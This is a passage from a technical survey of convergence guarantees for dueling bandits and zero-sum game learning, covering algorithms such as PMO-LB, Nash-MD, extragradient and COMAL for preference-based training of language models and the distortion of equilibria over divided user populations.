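| Method | Gap in round t | Guarantee | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent (2023) | t^(−1/8) | high probability | 100,000,000 |
| Mirror descent (2023) | t^(−1/6) | in expectation | 1,000,000 |
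| Playing the running average (2025) | t^(−1/5) | high probability | 100,000 |
| Log-barrier (2026) | t^(−1/4) | high probability | 10,000 |
| Exploring in shared random rounds (2025) | t^(−1/3) | in expectation | 1,000 |

Maiti and colleagues also prove a rate of t^(−1/4), for more general sets of strategies, but their players see the expected payoff of the mixed strategies in each round instead of the result of one random draw.

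### What the learner in a dueling bandit can see

Fiegel and colleagues note that the limit of t^(−1/4) depends on the row player not seeing the column player's choices. If it saw them, it could look only at the rounds in which the column player chose option 1. Row option 1 wins 38.3% of those rounds if ε is 0.05 and 28.3% if ε is −0.05, however close the column player is to equilibrium. These rounds make up about half of the total, so evidence about ε keeps accumulating at a steady rate. Players who see both choices can estimate every entry of the matrix with an error of order 1/√t, as long as they play every option in a reasonable share of rounds.

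The learner in a dueling bandit always has this information, but sparring throws it away, because each copy receives only its own results.

Both players have to randomise in the game used in the proof. A preference matrix with two options never requires this, so the game isn't a preference matrix either. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether two sparring copies face the same limit on preference matrices.

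Even when the learner sees both options, the matrix entries for bad options remain uncertain, because a good strategy rarely plays those options. One remedy is to add uniform exploration. The learner computes an equilibrium of the estimated matrix, plays it with probability 1 − α, and draws an option uniformly at random with probability α.

Hait and colleagues prove a rate for this strategy. With K options and exploration rate α, each pair comes up with probability at least (α/K)², so the error in any entry of the preference matrix after t rounds is at most of order K/(α√t), up to logarithms. Exploration adds a gap of order α. The sum of these two terms is smallest when α is about √K × t^(−1/4), and the gap is then of the same order. For ten options and a million rounds, α is 0.1, so the learner still makes one draw in ten at random. The rate is no better than for players who can't see each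 other's choices, because the learner explores poor options as often as promising ones.

### Why the learner can't just drop bad options

In an ordinary bandit, a learner can reach a rate of t^(−1/2) by eliminating options, because the remaining options are nearly as good as the best one and so are safe to explore evenly. Hait and colleagues use a three-option game to show why this fails for duels. With the sign convention used here, its preference matrix is as follows, where ε is small, positive and unknown.

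| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | −1 | 0 | ε |
| **3** | 0 | −ε | 0 |

Option 1 always beats option 2 and ties with option 3, while option 2 beats option 3 by a small margin ε. Suppose the learner wants to know whether it can safely play option 3 all the time. The best reply to option 3 is option 2, which scores ε, so the gap is 2ε. The learner can measure ε only by playing option 2 against option 3. But option 2 loses every duel against option 1, so an elimination method would drop it after a few duels and never measure ε.

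Continuing to test option 2 adds a lot of regret. If ε is 0.02, the learner needs about 2,500 duels between options 2 and 3 to detect the margin, ignoring constants, and each of those duels has a gap of 1.02. If ε is 0.001, it needs about a million duels. Saha and Krishnamurthy had already used this example to show that a learner can't estimate the gap of every pair of options to within a factor of two and still keep regret to order √T.

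This also rules out the standard proof for *soft elimination*, which relies on such estimates. In soft elimination, the learner plays bad options less and less often but never drops them. Saha and Schapire's method with offline regression avoids this obstacle with an extra assumption. Hait and colleagues say that, without contexts, this assumption limits the method to some of the games that have an equilibrium in single options.

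The learner doesn't need to know ε to play well. Always playing option 1 has a gap of zero. So does playing options 1 and 3 half the time each, because the wins of option 1 over option 2 more than make up for the narrow losses of option 3. A learner can therefore find a safe strategy without determining how safe option 3 would be by itself.

### How PMO-LB chooses its strategy

Hait and colleagues designed an algorithm that finds such strategies, called Phased Minimax Optimization with Log-Barrier Regularization, or PMO-LB. It still uses soft elimination, but with a different proof. The algorithm divides the duels into epochs, each twice as long as the one before, so a million duels take 20 epochs. Each epoch has four steps:

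1. The learner estimates each entry of the preference matrix by the average result for that pair in the previous epoch, or by zero if the pair never came up. Call the estimated matrix Q.
2. It computes the equilibrium (x, y) of a modified game in which the row player receives xᵀQy + γ × (the sum of ln x(i)) − γ × (the sum of ln y(j)), and the column player receives the negative of this.
3. In every duel of the epoch, it draws one option from x and the other from y, independently.
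4. It records the results for the next epoch and discards the older data.

The logarithmic terms are again a log-barrier. They penalize each player for giving any option a very small weight, so every option keeps some chance of being played. γ sets the strength of the penalty and shrinks like K/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

The calculation becomes simpler if the learner uses the fact that P is skew-symmetric. It can pool the results for (a, b) and (b, a), which makes Q skew-symmetric too. Swapping the players then flips the sign of the payoff in the modified game, and because the equilibrium is unique, x and y must be the same strategy. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that (Qx)ᵢ + γ/x(i) is the same number for every option i. The average of these numbers, weighted by x, is Kγ, since xᵀQx = 0. The estimated score of option i against x is therefore

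(Qx)ᵢ = γ × (K − 1/x(i)).

According to the estimates, no option beats x by more than Kγ. If an option loses to x by a large margin m, its weight is γ/(Kγ + m), or roughly γ/m. Worse options get less weight, which keeps the expected regret from exploring each one to at most γ per round. Uniform exploration gives them all the same weight, so the worst options add the most regret.

In the three-option game, with ε = 0.02 and accurate estimates, the formula gives these strategies.

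| γ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.5% | 1.5% | 33.0% | 0.029 |
| 0.001 | 66.8% | 0.15% | 33.0% | 0.003 |

With γ = 0.01, about 1% of duels are between options 2 and 3, so the learner keeps collecting evidence about ε while adding little regret. Option 1 still has more than enough weight to protect against option 2, whatever ε is.

Hait and colleagues prove a corresponding inequality for general zero-sum games. Suppose the row player switches to option i and the column player to option j, each against the other's current strategy. The sum of their estimated gains is then at most 2Kγ − γ/x(i) − γ/y(j). The proof depends on the two negative terms.

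### Why the gap shrinks like 1/√t

The estimation errors are largest for the options the learner has rarely played. The main idea of the proof is that the negative terms are also largest for these options. The argument is shorter for preference matrices with pooled results, where x and y are equal.

Let x′ be the strategy from the previous epoch. The pair (i, j) came up with frequency proportional to x′(i) × x′(j), so with high probability the error in the estimate for that pair is at most β/√(x′(i) × x′(j)), where β is of order 1/√t up to logarithmic factors.

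This bound involves the old strategy x′, but the gap depends on the new one, x. If x put a lot of weight on an option that x′ had hardly tested, the errors could be huge. Hait and colleagues rule this out with a *stability lemma*, proved by induction over the epochs, which states that no option's probability grows by more than a factor of 16K from one epoch to the next. If the lemma has held so far, consecutive estimates of the matrix are close enough for the next two strategies to be close as well. A change in one player's strategy also alters the problem the other player solves, but because the game is zero-sum, these effects cancel when the two players' conditions are added.

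By the lemma, 1/√(x′(i) × x′(j)) is at most 16K/√(x(i) × x(j)). The error in option i's total score against x is an average of the errors in its entries, weighted by x(j), so it is at most

(16Kβ/√x(i)) × the sum over j of √x(j) ≤ 16 × K^(3/2) × β/√x(i).

Add this to the estimated score, and the true score of option i against x is at most

Kγ − γ/x(i) + 16 × K^(3/2) × β/√x(i).

As x(i) gets smaller, the error term grows like 1/√x(i), but the negative term grows faster, like 1/x(i). For any x(i), their sum is at most 64K³β²/γ. PMO-LB sets γ = 16Kβ, which makes the whole bound 20K²β. The duality gap is twice the largest score, so it is at most 40K²β.

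The theorem for zero-sum games in general has the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t,

Gap(x(t), y(t)) ≤ C × K² × √(ln(K × ln t/δ)/t)

for some constant C. This was the first proof that players who see only single results and each other's choices can reach t^(−1/2) in every round. It needs no Condorcet winner and no unique equilibrium.

The bound is uninformative until it falls below 2, the largest possible gap. With ten options, δ = 5% and the constants in the proof, this takes about two billion duels. Such constants are usually pessimistic, and PMO-LB did much better than the bound in simulated security games, but the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the gap shrinks in very long runs.

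### The cost of many options

The factor K² also makes the proved rate, for ten options, about 32 times larger than the known lower bound, which was of order √(K/t). Since the gap shrinks like 1/√t, making up that factor takes about 1,000 times as many duels. Hait and colleagues suspected that K² could be improved.

They were right. In September 2026, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, by Yuheng Zhang, gave an algorithm whose gap is of order

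√(K/t) × (ln(Kt/δ))^(3/2)

in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithms, this matches the lower bound in both the number of options and the number of rounds.

The lower bound comes from games whose columns are all identical. These are ordinary bandits, not preference matrices, but similar reasoning applies to duels. Suppose one unknown option beats each of the others by ε, and the others all tie. A strategy with a gap below ε must put more than half its weight on that option, so the learner must have found it. Each duel tests at most two options, and detecting a margin of ε takes about 1/ε² duels, so the search takes on the order of K/ε² duels.

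Here is how the three methods that use both players' choices compare for ten options, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Gap in round t | Duels for a gap of 0.1 | Duels for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform exploration | √K × t^(−1/4) | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| PMO-LB | K² × t^(−1/2) | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Zhang's algorithm | √K × t^(−1/2) | 1,000 | 100,000 |

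By this rough count, PMO-LB overtakes uniform exploration only after K⁶ duels, or a million for ten options.

Zhang's algorithm returns to playing an average. It works in phases, each starting from a pair of *baseline* strategies whose gap is at most e. During a phase, the learner updates two background strategies, u and v, and plays a weighted average of the baseline, which has a fixed weight τ, and all the background strategies so far. The phase ends when the background strategies have a total weight of 3τ, and the resulting averages become the next baseline.

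The gap of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the gaps of its parts, so the baseline keeps the gap small while the background strategies are still poor. If A is the background strategies' total weight so far, the proof shows that their average has a gap of at most eτ/(4A). The mixture's gap is then at most

(τe + τe/4)/(τ + A).

This is 5e/4 at the start of the phase, when A is zero, and 5e/16 at the end, when A is 3τ, so the next phase can safely use e/2 in place of e.

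To improve u, the learner needs to estimate how each option does against v, but its duels use options drawn from the averages x and y. It can correct for this because it sees both options. If v gives option j three times as much weight as y does, the learner counts a result against j three times and divides by x(i) as usual. The players in Cai and colleagues' method didn't see j, so they couldn't make this correction and had to repeat each strategy many times.

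These corrections can make the estimates very noisy when the background strategies differ a lot from the averages. Zhang limits the noise in two ways. When the ratios between the background weights and the played weights are large, the learner takes a smaller step and adds less of u and v to the averages. The update also reduces u and v on the options where they exceed the averages by the largest factor. With both measures, the noise worsens the rate by at most a factor of K, up to logarithms.

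A phase that starts with a gap of e takes about K/e² duels. Since e halves with each phase, every phase takes about four times as long as the one before, and the current phase accounts for most of the duels. After t duels, e is therefore about √(K/t). The algorithm also needs less memory and computation than PMO-LB. It stores a few lists of K numbers and updates them with simple formulas, while PMO-LB stores K² estimates and solves a game at the start of every epoch.

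The constants are still large. With ten options and δ = 5%, the first phase lasts at least 48 million duels and only lowers the guaranteed gap from 2 to about 0.6.

### A good strategy every round and low regret as well

If the gap is at most C/√t in every round, regret is at most 2C√T, so each of these algorithms also has a regret guarantee. For PMO-LB, the bound is of order K²√T, up to logarithms, which is much worse than the √(KT) of sparring. For Zhang's algorithm, it is of order √(KT), up to logarithms. In theory, then, a dueling bandit algorithm can now have both low regret and a good strategy in every round.

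The same holds for best-response regret, which never exceeds half the sum of the gaps. Saha and Krishnamurthy's optimistic method bounds this regret at order K√T, and Zhang's result lowers the bound to √(KT), again up to logarithms. These results assume a fixed preference matrix, and neither PMO-LB nor Zhang's algorithm uses a context such as a search query or a prompt.

### When there is a Condorcet winner

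Sparring copies can also reach t^(−1/2) without seeing each other's choices if there is a Condorcet winner c. Ito and colleagues prove this for Tsallis-INF, the bandit algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically in that case. Write ω for the sum of 1/P(c,i) over all the other options. The expected square root of the gap in round t is then of order

ω × ln t/√t.

Because the gap is never more than 2, the expected gap is of this order too.

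Given the regret bound, the proof takes only a few lines. The upper bound on each copy's regret against c contains a negative term, −2√T × D, where D measures how far the copy's next strategy is from always playing c. A regret bound can omit this term, but keeping it shows that the copies' combined regret plus 2√T times their combined D is at most of order ω × ln T. The combined regret against c can't be negative, so the combined D is at most of order ω × ln T/√T. D is at least the sum of the square roots of the weights on the other options, so when D is small, those weights must be very small.

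This doesn't contradict the limit of t^(−1/4), because the games used to prove that limit have no equilibrium in single options. The result for Tsallis-INF also depends on the margins in a way that the results for PMO-LB and Zhang's algorithm do not. With ten options and margins of 0.2, ω is 45, and ω × ln t/√t is about 0.6 after a million duels. With margins of 0.02, the product is about 6, which is useless as a bound because the gap can't exceed 2. By comparison, √(K/t) is about 0.003 for any preference matrix with ten options, although the logarithmic factor that multiplies it is larger than the one for Tsallis-INF.

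In a very long run with fixed margins, Tsallis-INF can still have the smaller bound on the gap. If the expected square root of the gap is c(t)/√t, then in any given round there is at least a 90% chance that the square root is at most ten times that, which makes the gap at most 100 × c(t)²/t. This bound eventually falls below √(K/t) because c(t) grows only logarithmically. But it applies to one round at a time and allows a larger gap in up to 10% of cases, whereas the guarantees for PMO-LB and Zhang's algorithm cover all rounds at once.

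## Convergence proofs for training language models by self-play

All the rates so far get worse as the number of options K grows, and for a language model every possible answer is an option. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, too many for any learner to try each one even once. Proofs about language models therefore assume that the learner sees much more than the result of one duel.

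### Whole answers as options

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set up the game that most of this work uses. An option is a complete answer to a prompt. The language model is the mixed strategy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws an answer at random according to those probabilities. The entries of P come from a *preference model*, a second neural network that reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. A language model's payoff against another is twice its win rate minus one, and training aims for a von Neumann winner. Each prompt is a separate game, and the theorems treat one prompt at a time.

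A preference model can judge far more duels than people can. The proofs idealise this as *gradient feedback*, in which the learner receives the expected score (Px)ᵢ of every answer i against its current strategy x, usually without noise. Because the game is symmetric, a single model can play both sides.

Any low-regret method then produces a good average strategy, but the average is hard to use because it requires storing many versions of the network. At two bytes per parameter, a network with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes, so a thousand versions would take 16 terabytes. Fictitious play is even harder to use, because it also has to draw answers from all the past versions during training.

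Swamy and co-authors' *self-play preference optimisation* (2024) has a convergence guarantee. *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as an application of classical regret minimisation. It needs on the order of 1/ε² calls to the preference model, up to logarithmic factors, to find a strategy that no challenger beats more than 50% + ε of the time. That strategy is the average of all the versions of the network, and the theorem gives no guarantee for the final version. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) notes that self-play preference optimisation was the only method in its comparison that also handles tasks with several successive decisions.

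### Why plain self-play goes in circles

The simplest way to use gradient feedback is *multiplicative weights*. In each round, the learner multiplies every option's probability by a factor that depends on its score and then rescales:

new x(i) is proportional to x(i) × e^(h × (Px)ᵢ),

where h is the step size. In rock-paper-scissors, rock's score is the opponent's probability of scissors minus its probability of paper, and the other scores follow the same pattern. Starting from 50% rock with h = 1, self-play goes as follows.

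| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | paper | 0.50 |
| 4 | 21% | 61% | 18% | scissors | 0.79 |
| 9 | 14% | 10% | 76% | rock | 1.30 |
| 13 | 81% | 4% | 15% | paper | 1.32 |

The strategy keeps shifting toward the best reply to itself, so it circles the equilibrium and ends up further away than it started. The product of the three probabilities, which is largest at the equilibrium, shows this. Multiplying each probability by its factor e^(h × (Px)ᵢ) leaves the product unchanged, because the three scores (Px)ᵢ add up to zero. Rescaling then divides each probability by Z, the sum of x(i) × e^(h × (Px)ᵢ). Since eˢ is at least 1 + s, and the average score xᵀPx is zero, Z is at least 1. The product therefore shrinks in every round unless the strategy is already the equilibrium. A smaller step slows the movement away from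 the equilibrium but doesn't reverse it.

The average strategies can still be close to equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) studies versions of rock-paper-scissors with any number of options, where each option beats one neighbour and loses to the other. It proves that self-play has regret of order √T with fictitious play, and also with gradient descent from almost every starting point if the fixed step is large enough. The proof relies on the cycling, which makes the regret grow in a regular way.

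### The penalty for straying from a reference model

Most methods for language models stop the spiral by changing the game. They charge each player for moving away from a *reference model* μ, usually the model before preference training. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(x‖μ) = the sum over i of x(i) × ln(x(i)/μ(i)),

which is zero when x and μ are identical and positive otherwise. In the *KL-regularised game*, the row player receives

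xᵀPy − β × KL(x‖μ) + β × KL(y‖μ),

and the column player receives the negative of this. (The papers use win probabilities as payoffs, so β here is twice their constant.) Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The preference model is likely to be most accurate on the kind of answers the reference model writes, and a developer may want to stay close to a model that is known to be safe.

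The penalty also makes the equilibrium, q, unique. Setting derivatives to zero shows that q(i) is proportional to μ(i) × e^((Pq)ᵢ/β), so q is the reference model μ with more weight on answers that do well against q itself.

This is not the von Neumann winner of the original game. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, stress that q no longer guarantees a 50% win rate against every rival. The size of the loss follows from the definition of equilibrium. No rival u can have a positive payoff against q in the regularised game, so

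uᵀPq ≤ β × [KL(u‖μ) − KL(q‖μ)].

A rival close to the reference model can't beat q by much, but one far from it might. A uniform reference gives these results for the earlier three-option cycle, whose true equilibrium is (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

| β | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 37.7% | 30.3% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 42.3% | 41.2% | 16.4% | 0.033 |
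| 0.01 | 49.4% | 34.3% | 16.4% | 0.006 |

With a uniform reference over K options, the inequality limits any challenger's margin to β × ln K. This limit is harmless for three options, but for answers of 100 tokens, ln K is about 1,080, and β would have to be below 0.00001 to guarantee a margin of at most 0.01. The actual bias may be far smaller, but the general theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### Nash-MD

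Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, finds q by playing against a slightly more conservative version of itself. Each round has two steps:

1. Mix the current strategy with the reference: z(i) is proportional to x(i)^(1−hβ) × μ(i)^(hβ).
2. Improve on z by playing against it: new x(i) is proportional to z(i) × e^(h × (Pz)ᵢ).

The learner needs only the current model and the reference, and no earlier versions. The convergence proof is short, and it explains why the opponent should be z. It tracks the distance KL(q‖x) from the regularised equilibrium, using three facts:

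- By the definition of z, KL(q‖z) is at most (1 − hβ) × KL(q‖x) + hβ × [KL(q‖μ) − KL(z‖μ)].
- The second step changes the distance from KL(q‖z) to at most KL(q‖z) + h × zᵀPq + h²/2. This uses zᵀPz = 0, which holds by skew-symmetry.
- Since q is the regularised equilibrium, h × zᵀPq is at most hβ × [KL(z‖μ) − KL(q‖μ)].

When we add these up, the terms in square brackets cancel:

KL(q‖new x) ≤ (1 − hβ) × KL(q‖x) + h²/2.

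If the learner played against x instead, the third fact would contain KL(x‖μ), and the terms would no longer cancel.

Each round therefore removes a fraction hβ of the distance and adds an error of at most h²/2. With a fixed step, the distance shrinks quickly to about h/(2β) and may then stop shrinking. With steps that decrease like 2/(β(t + 2)), it goes to zero and is at most 2/(β²(T + 1)) after T rounds. Munos and colleagues' theorem has 32 in place of 2. The theorem holds for any preference matrix, with or without cycles, as long as the learner has exact scores and can set each answer's probability separately.

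### Looking one step ahead

The leftover error arises because the learner responds to an opponent that is about to move. The *extragradient* method corrects for this by making a trial move first. In rock-paper-scissors without a penalty, a plain step from (50%, 25%, 25%) leads to (49%, 32%, 19%), and the product of the probabilities falls from 0.0313 to 0.0298. If the learner instead computes the scores against this trial strategy and applies them to the original one, it arrives at (45%, 34%, 21%). The product then rises from 0.0313 to 0.0323, and the strategy has moved towards the equilibrium.

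Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to the regularised game:

1. Trial: x′(i) is proportional to x(i)^(1−hβ) × μ(i)^(hβ) × e^(h × (Px)ᵢ).
2. Update: new x(i) is proportional to x(i)^(1−hβ) × μ(i)^(hβ) × e^(h × (Px′)ᵢ).

They prove that KL(q‖x) shrinks by a factor of 1 − hβ in every round, with no leftover error if the scores are exact. This is called *linear convergence* because KL(q‖x) follows a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The proof requires h to be at most 1/(β + 4K + 2), so the guaranteed speed falls as the number of answers, K, grows.

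Tiapkin and colleagues start from a related method called Mirror Prox. Each half-step solves a small optimisation problem with one penalty for moving away from the reference and another for moving away from the current strategy. Solving these problems exactly gives the same pair of formulas. Their proof differs in allowing a step size of 1/(1 + β) for any number of answers, provided β is at most 1. The distance after T rounds is then at most (1/β) × (1 + β)^(−T).

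Even plain *mirror descent*, which uses only the first of the two formulas, converges in the regularised game if its steps are small enough. Liu and colleagues prove that its last iterate converges linearly for steps up to β/(β² + 2), although Zhou and colleagues list it as converging only on average. With steps this small, the penalty pulls the strategy inwards faster than the circling pushes it out.

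Here is how many rounds each theorem needs to guarantee that KL(q‖x) is at most 0.01, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

| Method | 10 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, decreasing steps | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Mirror descent, small steps | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| Extragradient (Zhou and colleagues) | 2,300 | 260,000 |
| Mirror Prox (Tiapkin and colleagues) | 73 | 73 |

The last two rows use the same update, so the table compares what people have proved more than how the methods behave. Tiapkin and colleagues know of no lower bound for this setting, so even 73 may not be the best possible.

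Both papers also cover the original game. If the reference is uniform and β is small enough for the target accuracy ε, the final strategy is within ε of unbeatable after on the order of K/ε rounds in Zhou and colleagues' analysis and 1/ε in Tiapkin and colleagues', ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors matter for language models. Tiapkin and colleagues' formula is (8 ln K/ε) × ln(8 ln K/ε), which gives about 14,000 rounds for ten options and about 12 million for answers of 100 tokens if every challenger is to win at most 51% of the time. They suggest a reference that is uniform over the options some equilibrium uses, but a developer wouldn't know those options in advance.

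### Methods that solve the original game directly

*Optimistic multiplicative weights* also looks ahead, but needs only one new set of scores per round because it uses the previous trial's scores to choose the next trial. It has no penalty and no reference model, so its target is an equilibrium of the original game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* proves that the last iterate converges linearly after an initial phase, provided some equilibrium gives every option positive weight. This proof does not require the equilibrium to be unique, whereas an earlier proof by Wei and co-authors did.

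The new proof also gives a much lower upper bound on the length of the initial phase. Let m be the smallest weight in the equilibrium that the method converges to. With K = 10 equally weighted options, m is 0.1. The main factor in the older bound is then e^(4 ln K/m), or 10⁴⁰, while in the new bound it is K²/m⁶, or 10⁸. But m can't exceed 1/K, so the new bound is still too large to be useful for large sets of answers.

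The condition that the equilibrium use every option is even more restrictive. It fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner and at least one other option. In an equilibrium that uses every option, each option must tie against the mixture, so no option can lose to all the others. A language model can produce a great deal of gibberish that would lose in this way. The theorem could apply to a short list of sensible answers, but hardly to everything a model might write.

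Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two options. This is consistent with the linear rate, which depends on the game and can be arbitrarily slow for some games. But it rules out a convergence guarantee for all zero-sum games that depends only on the number of options and rounds. As in the bandit case, the two-option games aren't preference matrices that require a mixed strategy, so the result doesn't directly settle how slow the method can be on preferences.

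Convergence can be slow when a better option starts with a very low probability. Suppose an option has a probability of one in a million and a score of 0.01 against the current strategy. With a step of 0.1, its log-probability rises by about 0.001 per round compared with the average option. It needs about 14,000 rounds to become common, and until then the strategy barely changes.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, COMAL, keeps the penalty but moves the reference. It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. The reason this works takes only a few lines. Let r be the current reference, q the regularised equilibrium and w an equilibrium of the original game. The formula for q gives

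KL(w‖q) = KL(w‖r) − wᵀPq/β − KL(q‖r).

No strategy beats w, so wᵀPq is at least zero. Each round therefore brings the strategy closer to w by at least KL(q‖r), the distance it moved in that round. In the three-option cycle with β = 0.1 and a uniform starting reference, KL(w‖q) falls from 0.087 to 0.015, then 0.003, then 0.0006 over three rounds.

Liu and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to an exact equilibrium for any β, even if the learner solves each regularised game only approximately, as long as it makes enough progress each time. They too assume an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every answer the initial model could give, and the theorem gives no convergence rate for the repeated procedure. Moving the reference also weakens the protection the penalty was meant to provide, because after many rounds the model may be writing answers very unlike those on which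 the preference model is accurate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this concern and respond mainly with experiments.

### Turning averages into last iterates

Cai and colleagues' method, which plays the running average of a background algorithm's strategies, gives the strongest guarantee for the original game. With gradient feedback, the learner can recover the background strategy's scores exactly by subtraction, so it doesn't have to repeat any strategy.

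When optimistic multiplicative weights runs in the background, the gap after T rounds is at most 8 ln K/T. This bound holds in every round and for every preference matrix, and it requires no penalty or condition on the equilibrium. With ten options, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 1,800 rounds.

This solves the problem for a table of probabilities but mostly leaves it unsolved for a neural network, because playing the running average means drawing answers from a mixture of all past networks, which last-iterate guarantees were supposed to avoid. Cai and colleagues list the need for a running average as a limitation. The subtraction also requires linear payoffs, and a KL penalty isn't linear.

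Cai and colleagues' objection to guarantees for a single round fixed in advance also applies to methods that choose β for a fixed number of rounds. The objection matters less for language models, because developers usually deploy only the final model, and switching to the average at the end is the most resource-intensive step.

### When the preferences must be learned too

All these theorems take P as given. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a learner that has to estimate P from single noisy duels while it looks for the equilibrium. To cope with the number of answers, they describe each one by a list φ of d numerical features and assume that

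Pr(a beats b) = s(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)).

Here s is a known increasing function, such as the logistic curve, and Θ is an unknown d by d skew-symmetric matrix. With 100 features, Θ has 4,950 unknown entries no matter how many answers there are.

If each option has two features and Θ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the expression inside s is φ₁(a) × φ₂(b) − φ₂(a) × φ₁(b). When every option has the features (score, 1), this becomes the score of a minus the score of b, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If three options instead have feature vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, each option beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. More complicated patterns need a Θ of higher *rank*, which rises by roughly two for each independent pattern that Θ combines.

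Lee and colleagues' main result is that errors in the estimated preferences do less harm than one would expect. The idea is easiest to see if we work with the preference matrix directly. Let E be the true matrix minus the estimate, q the regularised equilibrium of the estimate and u the best reply to q in the true regularised game. Write G for the payoff of u against q. In the estimated game u can't gain anything against q, so G is at most uᵀEq. Since E is skew-symmetric, qᵀEq = 0, and we can subtract it:

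G ≤ (u − q)ᵀEq ≤ e × (the total difference between u and q),

where e is the largest entry of Eq in absolute value. The penalty makes large deviations expensive, which limits the total difference to √(2G/β). Substituting this and solving for G gives G ≤ 2e²/β. With an error of 0.01 and β = 0.1, the best reply gains at most 0.002. Without the penalty, the same argument gives only 0.01.

This squaring leads to low regret. If the learner explores for n rounds and then commits to the equilibrium of its estimate, e² is of order 1/n, so the total regret is of order n + T/(βn). The best choice of n makes this of order √(T/β), whereas exploring and then committing usually has regret of order T^(2/3). Lee and colleagues prove a bound of order √(rT/β), up to logarithmic factors, if Θ has rank at most 2r. Apart from those factors, the bound doesn't grow with the number of features when the features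 are varied enough.

A second algorithm lets one player use the estimated equilibrium while the other explores. Its regret is of order d⁴ × (ln T)²/β, but this counts only the first player's gap, so people who see the exploring player's answers could still get poor ones. Both results measure gaps in the regularised game, and they assume that the learner knows the features, can explore all of their directions and can compute the equilibrium of any estimated game. In practice, computing that equilibrium would require one of the algorithms above.

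### From tables to neural networks

The guarantees in this section apply to a table with a separate adjustable number for each answer. In a neural network, training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Many of the updates also require solving an optimisation problem in every round, which a network can only do approximately, by taking gradient steps.

Tiapkin and colleagues calculate how accurate those solutions have to be. If β = 0.1 and the final strategy should be within one percentage point of unbeatable in the regularised game, their theorem requires every answer's log-probability to be correct to within about 0.00000002, apart from a constant shared by all answers. Their practical version takes one or a few gradient steps per update, which the theorem doesn't cover. Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner problem by rewriting their update as a single gradient step. This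 is exact for a tabular policy if the learner draws pairs of answers uniformly from all possible answers. Almost all possible answers are meaningless text, so in practice Zhou and colleagues draw varied answers from the current model.

Noise in the scores is another gap between theory and practice. Zhou and colleagues show that it leaves an expected error of up to 2σ² × ln(3K)/β, where σ² is the variance of the noise in each score. For K = 10 options and β = 0.1, this is 68σ². With one duel per option, σ² can be 1, and the bound is then useless because the distance from a uniform start to the equilibrium is at most 2.3. With 10,000 duels per option in each half-step, the bound falls to about 0.007. A training run can't collect that many duels for every prompt, and it uses each prompt only a few times. It therefore relies on what the model learns from one prompt carrying over to others, which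 these theorems don't cover.

Finally, the quality of the equilibrium depends on the accuracy of the preference model. If every entry of the learned matrix is within δ of the truth, no answer truly beats the learned equilibrium by more than δ. But a preference model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about unusual answers, and training will favour any answer the model overrates. Preference models also often prefer whichever answer comes first, as Lee and colleagues point out. The learned matrix is then not skew-symmetric, so the game lacks the symmetry that the proofs require. Making each comparison in both orders and averaging the results restores the symmetry, but it doesn't correct the model's other mistakes.

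## Proofs about how the equilibrium treats a divided population

Even a perfectly accurate preference matrix combines the preferences of people who may disagree. As a result, an equilibrium can be unbeatable on average and still give a large minority nothing they want.

In the earlier case, 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, so the equilibrium always plays A. If a few users switch to B, it always plays B instead. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses a near-tie like this to object to both the equilibrium and ordinary reward training. Reward training also leads to always producing A, because the score model rates A slightly higher and the program maximises that score.

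The case looks worse if the two groups care to different degrees. Suppose the 51% value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is 0.0051 for A and 0.49 for B. If everyone always picks the option they prefer, however slightly, the equilibrium still plays A, although B is worth about 96 times as much on average.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

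Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this kind of ratio *distortion*. It is the average utility of the best option divided by the average utility of what a method chooses, assuming unlimited comparisons and the population for which the method does worst. In the example the ratio is 96, and a weak enough majority preference would make it arbitrarily large.

To get a finite bound, Gölz and colleagues assume that people with weak preferences answer less consistently. Each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every option and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

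Pr(the user picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (u(a) − u(b)))).

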